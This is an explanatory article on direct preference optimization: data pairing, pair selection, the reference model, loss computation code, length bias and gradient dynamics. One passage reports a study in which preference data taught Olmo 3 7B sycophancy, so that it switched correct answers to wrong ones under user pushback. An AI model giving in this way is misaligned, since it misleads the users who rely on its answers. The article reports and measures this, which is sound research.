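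Their explanation is that a fixed pairing reveals which response is labeled as chosen. If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bold type alone identifies the chosen response 75% of the time, and more data from the same two models will not change that. Length can also reveal the label: Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. But length can't be the full explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairings had almost no length difference and still gave poor results. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting ranked a random chosen solution above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pairing and 100% for another.

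When Curci and colleagues drew the responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of the four models they trained improved more than with single pairings. Gemma 2 2B's average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All four remained well below the results with judged data. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not remove the stylistic clues directly. They also don't explain why Geng and colleagues' single pairings did so well. The two groups used different prompts and mostly different models, and nobody has yet shown which difference is responsible.

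A fixed pairing can also teach a model traits that nobody intended. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions and then had the user dispute its correct answers. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO model did so 32% of the time.

The preference data contains about 125,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Blank and colleagues searched the data for cases where a user corrects a fact and found 11, none of which rewarded giving in to the user. But Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on the pairs from these two models raised the rate of giving in to 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%.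 Training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did.

Across 15 further pairings, the ratio between the two source models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so the trait seems to be spread thinly across the data. The swapped labels are strong evidence that the difference between the two sources caused the change. Reading individual records is therefore not enough, and developers also need to test the two source models.

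### How different the two responses should be

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the gap. They also trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using responses that a reward model had sorted by quality. Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. They think pairs with wide gaps help mainly because their chosen responses tend to be better.

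The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Both find that making the rejected response worse stops helping once the gap is reasonably wide. Pan and colleagues' evidence for the importance of chosen-response quality comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, better chosen responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points. Geng and colleagues, who average over 11 benchmarks, also find that chosen responses much weaker than the model limit the gain. Pan and colleagues go further, arguing that a model can't be expected to become much better than its chosen responses, but their formula doesn't require that limit. When β is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, the formula gives a policy that exactly matches the source of the chosen responses. With a smaller β, the policy overshoots that source.

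In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied which preference pairs to leave out of training. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with different splits and classed the pairs with the highest average loss as difficult. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty is partly a property of the pair. Dropping the difficult pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO.

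Gao and colleagues argue that these difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help, which suggests that wrong labels are not the problem. In tests with Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A pair could also have a high loss because it reflects a minority preference. The filter would then remove preferences that DPO already tends to override.

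Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call a pair difficult when an AI judge's ratings of the two responses differ only slightly. In about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of judged responses, the ratings differ by less than one point. They too found that DPO did best on pairs with wide gaps and worst on pairs with narrow ones, though they did not hold the quality of the chosen responses fixed.

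They propose keeping the difficult pairs but training only on the chosen response, with the SFT loss. On Llama 3 8B, DPO followed by SFT on the 7,387 closest pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% to 14.42%. On Arena-Hard, another judged test, the same model did worse than with plain DPO. Treating more pairs as difficult, so that about a quarter of the data went to SFT, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.48%.

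Pang and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' filter, with mixed results. It did slightly worse than plain DPO on Llama 3 8B, at 8.85%, and far worse on the instruction-tuned version, at 3.25% against 19.53% for plain DPO. On Qwen 2.5 7B it did better, at 3.12% against 2.38%. Both groups found that difficult pairs can harm DPO, but their results differ on whether discarding those pairs reliably helps. Keeping only pairs with very wide gaps at least saves computation. Lee and colleagues trained on 5,000 of 16,500 pairs, chosen for the largest differences in reasoning quality, and on hard mathematics problems came within 0.65 points of the result from the full set. Another approach drops pairs whose responses have very similar representations inside the model.

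### The starting model and the reference model

DPO usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, because a pretrained model's continuations would make poor preference pairs. The reference model also limits how probable DPO can make an answer, because the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of one in a billion, and the answer's reward is 1 point higher than every other answer's. With β = 0.1, the best policy makes it about 22,000 times more probable, which is still only about 1 in 45,000. Running SFT first can raise the probability of such answers enough for DPO to make them common.

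The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint (the saved model weights) that the policy starts from. Every log-ratio therefore starts at zero, and any later change comes from the preference data. If the reference were the pretrained model instead, each response would start with an implicit reward that reflected the effects of SFT.

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes the responses that people compare. But developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses came from somebody else's SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they train a substitute by running SFT on only the dataset's prompts and chosen responses. This brings the reference closer to the model that wrote the responses, but the match is imperfect because that model also wrote the rejected ones.

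With delta learning, other models write both responses, so the SFT checkpoint serves only as the starting model and the reference for measuring change. The reference can also change during training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses an online procedure in which each round produces new pairs and uses the latest model as the next reference. The penalty then applies only to change since the previous round, so over several rounds the model can move much further from its original SFT checkpoint.

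## Scoring both responses and computing the loss

A DPO training step starts by scoring the chosen and rejected responses from the dataset, so the policy doesn't generate any text. Scoring a 500-token response takes one run through the network, because every token is already known and the network can compute its predictions for all positions at once. Generating the same response would take about 500 runs, one after another.

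Both responses go through the same calculation. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" are not inputs to the model and only determine which score gets a minus sign in the loss.

### From text to a score

The program first joins the prompt to each response, producing two sequences that start the same way. For a chat model, it also applies the chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes an open-source training tool that applies the template automatically if the dataset is stored as conversations. In a longer conversation, the prompt includes everything before the last reply, even the assistant's earlier replies.

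The program then converts the text to tokens and adds padding (filler tokens that make all sequences in a batch equally long). Chosen and rejected sequences usually share a batch. According to an older version of Hugging Face's documentation, this is because one forward pass (a run of the input through the network) is faster than two.

The network predicts the next token at each position, so the score of the first response token comes from the last position of the prompt. To align each prediction with the token it predicts, PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.sequence_processing* drops the first token from the targets and the last position from the outputs, then picks out the log-probability of each actual next token.

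Here is the calculation for the prompt "The sky is" and the response "blue.", with invented log-probabilities.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Log-probability | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | sky | −5.2 | 0 |
| The sky | is | −1.1 | 0 |
| The sky is | blue | −0.4 | 1 |
| The sky is blue | full stop | −0.3 | 1 |
| The sky is blue. | end marker | −0.1 | 1 |
| The sky is blue. (end marker) | padding | ignored | 0 |

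The mask is a list of ones and zeros. Multiplying the token log-probabilities by it removes the prompt and padding, and the remaining numbers add up to −0.8, the log-probability of the response. The prompt still affects the score because every prediction depends on it, but the score doesn't include the prompt's own probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule of counting only the response tokens, and all of them. These include the end marker, because without it the score wouldn't reflect whether the response stopped in the right place.

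With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the network produces about 134 million logits for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which take up 537 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. After the softmax, the score uses only one probability per response token.

The reference model scores the same two sequences in the same way, so each pair ends up with four numbers. This Python code, written for the PyTorch library, does the whole calculation for a batch of pairs:

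```python
def score(model, tokens, mask):                 # mask: 1 for response tokens, 0 for the rest
    logps = model(tokens).logits[:, :-1].log_softmax(-1)    # predictions at every position
    actual = tokens[:, 1:].unsqueeze(-1)                    # the tokens that really come next
    logps = logps.gather(-1, actual).squeeze(-1)            # keep only their log-probabilities
    return (logps * mask[:, 1:]).sum(-1)                    # add them up over the response

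pol_c, pol_r = score(policy, chosen, mask_c), score(policy, rejected, mask_r)
with torch.no_grad():                           # the reference model is frozen
    ref_c, ref_r = score(reference, chosen, mask_c), score(reference, rejected, mask_r)

margin = beta * ((pol_c - ref_c) - (pol_r - ref_r))         # difference of the log-ratios
loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin).mean()                         # average over the batch
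```

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published subtracts in a different order but gives the same result. For each model, it subtracts the rejected response's log-probability from the chosen response's. It then subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's.

### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −42 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one. The rejected response is then about 55 times (e⁴) as likely as the chosen one under the reference model.

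| Stage | Policy: chosen | Policy: rejected | Log-ratios | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | −42 | −38 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Later, version 1 | −41 | −43 | +1 and −5 | 0.6 | 0.4375 |
| Later, version 2 | −45 | −47 | −3 and −9 | 0.6 | 0.4375 |

At the first step the policy is still a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin is therefore also zero, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. This holds for every pair, however good or bad the responses are, even if the model strongly favours the rejected one.

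In version 1, the chosen response gained 1 (from −42 to −41) and the rejected one lost 5 (from −38 to −43). Multiplying these changes by β gives implicit rewards of 0.1 and −0.5, and a margin of 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.646, so the policy now implies a 65% chance that a person would prefer the chosen response. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Version 2 has the same loss as version 1, although the chosen response is now 20 times less probable than it was at the start and the rejected response about 8,100 times less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so lowering both policy scores by 4 leaves it unchanged. An SFT loss on the chosen response would differ, at 41 for version 1 and 45 for version 2. In version 2, the missing probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which the loss does not measure. This matters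 in practice because the probabilities of both responses often fall.

### Long responses and short ones

Each score is a sum over tokens, so a long response can affect the margin more than a short one. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both responses. A chosen response of 400 tokens then has a log-ratio of +4, and a rejected response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of +1. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.3, and the loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. If the shorter response is the chosen one, the margin is −0.3.

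Sources disagree about which way this bias runs. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that summing overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and so makes models wordy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that summing can favour short responses, since every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. But the log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with length. Lu, Li and colleagues' argument doesn't always hold either, because if every token had lost 0.01 instead of gaining it, the longer response would have had the lower implicit reward.

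The effect of length on the implicit reward is easier to predict for responses that the policy writes itself. The average log-ratio over these responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative and builds up token by token, so longer responses tend to get higher implicit rewards. *LaSeR* (2025) found this pattern in 32 solutions that a reasoning model wrote to one competition mathematics problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result for DPO, in which the implicit reward was only weakly related to length on data like the training pairs but substantially related to it on the trained policy's own responses.

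To test the effect on training, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2 on each set, with ordinary DPO and with their own method, SamPO, which scores an equal number of tokens from both responses by picking tokens at random from the longer one. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the SFT model's average was 49.7.

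| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The two sets may differ in more than length, so the gap between them is weak evidence by itself. The middle row is better evidence because the data are identical and only the scoring changes. With equal token counts, the average stayed at the SFT model's level instead of falling about 9 points below it.

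A simpler remedy is to divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In the example where every token gained 0.01, both averages are 0.01, so the margin is correctly zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) specifies that the count includes the end marker if the code scores it.

Averaging makes the log-ratios much smaller, so β has to be larger. Suppose the chosen response in the worked example has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 20. In version 1 the averages are +0.017 and −0.25. With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.027, and the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.680. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used β = 5 to train a small mathematics model with averaged log-ratios. That value would make the margin here 1.33.

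A β of 5 is less strict than it looks because it applies to a per-token average. It has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.1 on a 50-token response and 0.001 on a 5,000-token response, so the penalty for drifting is much weaker on long responses. Averaging also breaks part of the derivation of DPO. Two responses of different lengths have different effective values of β, so their β × ln Z(x) terms no longer cancel.

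The evidence on whether averaging helps is mixed. Lu and colleagues tried it on Tülu 2, rescaling the averaged values so that the margins stayed about as large as before. The trained model's responses were 283 tokens long on average, compared with 372 after ordinary DPO and 262 before training. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.5%, slightly lower than the 15.0% with ordinary DPO. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that averaging significantly lowered scores on two other judged tests, and argues that a high average reward per token can come at the expense of the response's total reward.

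Developers differ on whether to sum or average. Hugging Face sums by default and offers averaging as an option. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo and Tülu models, averages by default, according to its *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. Hugging Face also has a setting that reduces or removes the weight of tokens beyond the length of the shorter response.

### Storing the reference scores

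The reference model never changes in ordinary DPO, so its score for each response stays the same. The program can therefore score the whole dataset with it once before training, save two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory. For the 271,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 preference data, those numbers take up about 2 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter reference model in 16-bit precision.

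Lambert puts the saving at about 50% of peak memory, which is probably too high for runs that update all the weights. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes for each of the policy's weights, to hold the weight, a more precise copy, the gradient and two running averages. A 16-bit reference model adds only 2 bytes per weight, so removing it saves about a ninth of the total, not counting memory for intermediate results. Storing the scores also saves computation if training goes through the dataset several times. However, Ai2 warns users that no training losses appear until the program has finished scoring the dataset.

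Hugging Face doesn't allow stored scores when the reference model changes during training or when the data arrive as a stream. LoRA offers another way to save the memory. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so the original weights can serve as the reference model. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, normally shares the weights this way for LoRA runs.

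### Errors that spoil the scores

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the first loss should be 0.693, apart from small rounding differences. A different value means that the two models' scores don't match. This check can't catch a mistake that affects both models equally, because every log-ratio is still zero.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Dropout left on in the reference model | The first loss isn't 0.693, and scoring the same response twice gives two different results |
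| Stored scores from another model, tokenizer or chat template | The first loss isn't 0.693, and the implicit rewards start far from zero |
| Different formatting for chosen and rejected responses | The loss falls unusually fast, but the model's answers don't improve |
| A chat template that differs from the one in later use | Both models give low scores from the start, and the training curves look normal but the deployed model changes little |
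| Predictions lined up with the wrong tokens | The first loss is correct, but scores are extremely low, perhaps −10 per token |
| Prompt tokens counted | Logged log-probabilities become more negative as prompts get longer |
| Responses truncated | Many sequences have exactly the maximum length, and some pairs stay at 0.693 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. In a reference model, it only adds noise. If the noise pushes half of the margins to 0.5 and the other half to −0.5, the average loss starts at 0.724, because the negative margins raise the loss more than the positive ones lower it. Hugging Face turns dropout off in both models by default.

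Including the prompt in the scores is the easiest mistake to miss. With summed scores, it doesn't change the loss, because the prompt is the same in both sequences and its contribution cancels. Suppose a 100-token prompt has gained 10 in log-probability since training began. In version 1 of the worked example, the log-ratios become +11 and +5 instead of +1 and −5, and the margin is still 0.6. With averaged scores, the mistake does change the loss. Dividing the new log-ratios by the full lengths of 160 and 120 tokens gives 0.069 and 0.042, a difference of 0.027 instead of 0.267.

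Truncation, by contrast, can harm training without raising an error. Hugging Face's default limit is 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together, and its tool cuts off anything beyond that. Two long mathematical solutions may lose their final answers, so the loss compares only their openings. If the responses differ only after the cut, or if the prompt fills the whole limit, the two scored sequences are identical and the model learns nothing from the pair. A truncated response also loses its end marker, so its score doesn't reflect when to stop. Fireworks AI skips pairs that are too long, which leaves a smaller dataset than expected. Prignano and colleagues avoided the problem by setting a limit of 65,536 tokens, which was long enough for every pair they used.

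Developers can find most formatting and masking errors before training by converting a few sequences back into text and printing only the tokens whose mask is 1. The printout should contain the whole response, including the end marker, and nothing else.

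## How one gradient step changes the probabilities

After scoring a pair, the program computes the gradient of the loss and uses it to update the policy's weights. The formula for this gradient explains much of DPO's behaviour during training.

### Deriving the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of two derivatives: that of the loss with respect to the margin, and that of the margin with respect to the weights. The loss is −ln σ(margin), and the derivative of σ(z) is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), so the first derivative is

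−σ(margin) × (1 − σ(margin)) ÷ σ(margin) = −(1 − σ(margin)) = −σ(−margin)

At a margin of 0.6, for example, σ(−0.6) is 0.354, so raising the margin by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0035.

The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the second derivative. If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights,

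∇ margin = β × [∇ ln π(chosen) − ∇ ln π(rejected)]

Multiplying the two results gives

∇ loss = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ ln π(chosen) − ∇ ln π(rejected)]

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. One step on one pair therefore changes the weights by

learning rate × β × σ(−margin) × [∇ ln π(chosen) − ∇ ln π(rejected)]

The first term in the brackets is the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, so adding it pushes that response's probability up. Subtracting the second term pushes the rejected response's probability down. Both terms have the same multiplier, which includes β and the gradient weight, σ(−margin). The reference model affects the step only through the gradient weight.

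Rafailov and colleagues give this formula correctly in the main text of the DPO paper. Their derivation in Appendix A.4 swaps the two responses and ends with σ(margin) instead of σ(−margin). With the appendix's version, training would push hardest on the pairs that the model already separates best.

### The gradient weight and β

At the first step every margin is zero, so every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) includes a short derivation confirming that the weight falls as the margin grows. The weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, so a pair that the implicit reward ranks contrary to its label has about seven times the weight of one that it ranks in line with its label by the same amount. A mislabelled pair will therefore keep a high weight as long as the implicit reward strongly favours the response labelled as worse.

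The weight also makes training settle where the model's predicted preferences match the recorded ones. In the earlier example, seven of ten people preferred response A. If m is the margin in A's favour, their seven records push A up with weight σ(−m), and the other three push it down with weight σ(m). The pushes balance when σ(m), the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A, is 0.7, because 7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7.

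β appears twice in the formula, once as a multiplier and once inside the margin. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point out that its effect therefore depends on how far training has gone. The table gives β times the gradient weight, which is the strength of the push before the learning rate.

| Chosen log-ratio minus rejected log-ratio | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
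| −6 | 0.065 | 0.998 |
| 0 (first step) | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.000000002 |

The pushes start ten times as strong with β = 1 as with β = 0.1, but they almost vanish once the log-ratios differ by 6. With β = 0.1 they are still substantial at a difference of 20. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model because the pushes fade at a smaller difference.

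These figures are for plain gradient descent. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. With RMSprop, multiplying every pair's gradient by the same number makes little difference to the step, so the gradient weight matters mainly because it gives some pairs more influence than others.

### When each response has its own logit

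The simplest model to try the formula on is one whose only weights are one logit per response. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.20, the rejected one 0.30, and all other responses together 0.50. Let β be 0.1 and the learning rate 10. This learning rate is far larger than in real training, but it makes the changes easy to see.

The log-probability of a response is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. That logarithm is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the brackets of the formula. This leaves +1 for the chosen response's logit, −1 for the rejected response's logit and 0 for all others. The first step therefore raises the chosen response's logit by 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount.

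Adding 0.5 to a logit multiplies its exponential by 1.65, and subtracting 0.5 multiplies it by 0.61. The probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 become 0.330, 0.182 and 0.500, which add up to 1.012. Dividing by this total gives 0.326, 0.180 and 0.494.

The gap between the logits has grown by 1 since the start, so the margin is 0.1 and the gradient weight is 0.475. The second step moves each logit by 0.475.

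| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Gradient weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| After step 1 | 0.326 | 0.180 | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.644 |
| After step 2 | 0.464 | 0.099 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.600 |

In this model the chosen response must gain probability at every step. If a step moves the logits by s, the chosen response's new probability is

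p(chosen) × e^s ÷ [p(chosen) × e^s + p(rejected) × e^(−s) + p(everything else)]

Dividing the top and bottom by e^s leaves p(chosen) on top. The bottom becomes p(chosen) + p(rejected) × e^(−2s) + p(everything else) × e^(−s). Since s is always positive, both exponentials are below 1, so the bottom is below 1 and the chosen response's probability rises. By the same argument, the rejected response's probability falls.

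The total probability of all other responses can rise or fall. With a learning rate of 1, the first step would move the logits by only 0.05, and this total would rise from 0.500 to 0.502 because the rejected response would lose a little more probability than the chosen one gained.

*SGDPO* (2025) differentiates the loss with respect to the two probability ratios, π(chosen) ÷ ref(chosen) and π(rejected) ÷ ref(rejected). Once training has separated the ratios, the derivative for the rejected ratio is larger, and the paper infers that this ratio changes faster. But in the second step of the example above, the chosen ratio rises by 0.69, from 1.63 to 2.32, while the rejected ratio falls by 0.27, from 0.60 to 0.33. The derivative measures how sensitive the loss is to a ratio, but how far the ratio moves depends on the weights.

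### From whole responses to tokens

A real model produces one logit per vocabulary entry at each position, rather than a single logit for the whole response. The push on a response is the sum of the pushes at its positions. At each position in the chosen response, the push on the logit of the token that appears there is one minus that token's probability. The push on every other logit is minus the probability of its own token. For the rejected response, the signs are reversed.

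Take the three-token vocabulary from the first section, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose the response contains the second token.

| Token | Probability | Push if the response is chosen | Push if the response is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.67 | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| second (present) | 0.24 | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| third | 0.09 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

DPO then multiplies all these numbers by the learning rate, β and the gradient weight. The pushes at each position add up to zero.

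The upward push on a chosen token shrinks as the token becomes more likely, falling to +0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The downward push on a rejected token grows as the token becomes less likely, reaching −0.99 at a probability of 0.01. Most of the matching upward push then goes to tokens that are already likely. This causes the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to the most likely one.

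The pair about freezing rice shows how the two sets of pushes combine. The chosen response begins "Yes. Cool it within an hour" and the rejected one begins "Yes, cooked rice freezes very well".

| Position | Chosen | Rejected | Combined push on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2 | full stop | comma | +1 on the full stop, −1 on the comma, 0 on all others |
| 3 onwards | Cool … | cooked … | Separate pushes in separate contexts |

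At the first position, both responses have the same token after the same prompt, so the two pushes cancel exactly. At the second position, the preceding text is still the same but the tokens differ, so the pushes cancel on every token except the period and the comma. This leaves the same pattern as in the separate-logit example. From the third position on, the preceding text includes "Yes." in one response and "Yes," in the other, so the pushes no longer act on the same predictions.

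Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, makes the same point with a response that begins "I think" and another that begins "I don't believe". Only the pushes on "I" cancel completely, and all the pushes would cancel if the responses were identical. Pan and colleagues similarly note that DPO gets little signal from a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same source.

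The loss doesn't distinguish the tokens that made a response better from the rest. It applies the same β and gradient weight to the full stop after "Yes" as to the advice about reheating. Common tokens like this full stop make up much of a typical pair. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 kinds of token made up 55% of all response tokens in Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data and 86% of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses.

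Saini and colleagues tested how much information these tokens carry about preferences by editing pairs of responses and having a separate reward model choose between them. Its choices matched the human labels 67.8% of the time on complete responses, but only 51.7% of the time, close to chance, when just the frequent tokens were left. Removing the frequent tokens lowered the match to 61.4%, while removing equally many tokens at random lowered it to 56.7%. The comparison with random deletion is the most informative because deleting words makes text incoherent.

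They then left the frequent tokens out of the score during training but kept them in the text the model reads. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.7% with ordinary DPO to 52.8%. The excluded tokens include the full stop and the comma, so in the rice example training would no longer push the model toward one punctuation mark over the other after "Yes".

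### One set of weights for every response

A gradient step cannot set logits directly. It changes weights that all responses share, so the push on one response also moves the other.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the size of this effect for a small step. Let u be ∇ ln π(chosen) and d be ∇ ln π(rejected). Each is a list with one number per weight. The inner product u·d multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when the two responses depend on the weights in similar ways. If k is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight,

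change in ln π(chosen) ≈ k × (u·u − u·d)

change in ln π(rejected) ≈ k × (u·d − d·d)

A model with two weights is enough to show the three possible outcomes.

| u | d | u·u | d·d | u·d | Chosen changes by | Rejected changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 | +5k | −5k |
| (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 5 | 9 | 6 | −1k | −3k |
| (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 9 | 5 | 6 | +3k | +1k |

The margin grows in all three rows, so the loss falls. In the second row, the chosen response still loses probability, which is an example of likelihood displacement. In the third row, the rejected response gains probability, which is a problem if the aim is to stop the model from writing it. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when training models to summarise Reddit posts. They also found that d is often longer than u, which makes the second row's outcome more likely. In a toy experiment in *Rethinking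 DPO* (2025), both probabilities fell towards zero.

The separate-logit example belongs in the first row. Its inner product is −0.12, well below the squared lengths of 0.98 and 0.78.

A step also changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair, because all responses depend on the same weights. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses a simplified model in which each response has a list of features, and the weights determine how much each feature raises a response's probability. A step moves the weights along the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response gives safety advice and the rejected one doesn't, the step favours safety advice wherever it appears, even in answers to other prompts. Features that both responses have equally cancel out, so the step leaves their weights unchanged.

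Kim and colleagues tested this by tracking two extra responses to the same prompt, a light paraphrase of the chosen response and a response independent of both in the pair. One step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and barely affected the independent one. With many pairs, the steps interfered with each other because an update for one pair also changed the probabilities of responses with related meanings in other pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest this interference as one possible cause of likelihood displacement.

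### Three factors in the spread of an update

Ren and Sutherland give a general formula for how a step on one example changes the model's prediction on another:

change in log-probabilities on the observed example ≈ −learning rate × A × K × G

G is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the logits, so it gives the direction and strength of the push. For SFT, G is the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Combined with the minus sign in the formula, G produces the token-level pushes described above.

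K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the logits on the two examples depend on the model's weights. It multiplies the gradients of the logits on one example by those on the other. K is large when the dependence is similar, so the push carries over, and close to zero when the logits depend on different weights.

The matrix A turns changes in logits into approximate changes in log-probabilities on the observed example. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. In the separate-logit example with a learning rate of 1, the logits change by +0.05, −0.05 and 0. The weighted average is −0.005, so the formula gives log-probability changes of +0.055, −0.045 and +0.005. The exact values are +0.054, −0.046 and +0.004. The approximation is less accurate for larger steps.

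Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They train it for one step on an image of a 4. This step raises the probability of the answer "4" on another image of a 4. It also raises the probability of "4" on an image of a 9, because a 9 looks like a 4 and K is large. On an image of a 0, almost nothing changes. These effects accumulate over many steps, so partway through training the network gives images of 4s an unusually high probability of being 9s. According to Ren's thesis, the pattern fades as training nears convergence.

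We can predict such accumulated effects only if the similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training. Ren tracked K over 1,000 passes through the digits. After about the first 30 passes, K's size still changed a lot, but the ranking of how strongly the digits influenced one another stayed roughly the same.

For DPO the formula has two pushes:

change ≈ −learning rate × A × [K(observed, chosen) × G(chosen) − K(observed, rejected) × G(rejected)]

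Each G now includes β and the gradient weight, and for whole responses the formula sums over the tokens. The two K terms differ, so a third response can be close to the chosen response and far from the rejected one, or the reverse.

Ren also tracked how SFT on 5,000 examples changed the probabilities of other responses, using models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Rephrasings of the training response gained probability at first because they resembled it. As that effect faded, they lost probability because all the probabilities must sum to 1. Scrambled sentences lost probability throughout. Most surprisingly, the models kept becoming more likely to answer a prompt with the correct answer to a different training prompt. Ren suggests that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model reuses a fact or phrase from the wrong context, but the experiment did not test that directly.

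### What SFT and unlikelihood training lack

The DPO step has three parts that simpler methods leave out or hold fixed.

| Method | Multiplier on the push up | Multiplier on the push down |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen response | 1 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood baseline | 1 | α, a constant |
| DPO | β × gradient weight | β × gradient weight |

SFT doesn't directly lower the probability of the rejected response. Because probabilities sum to 1, making the chosen response more likely must make some other responses less likely, but responses similar to the chosen one often become more likely too. If the rejected response closely resembles the chosen one, SFT can therefore raise the probability of both. SFT's push on each token also shrinks as that token's probability approaches 1.

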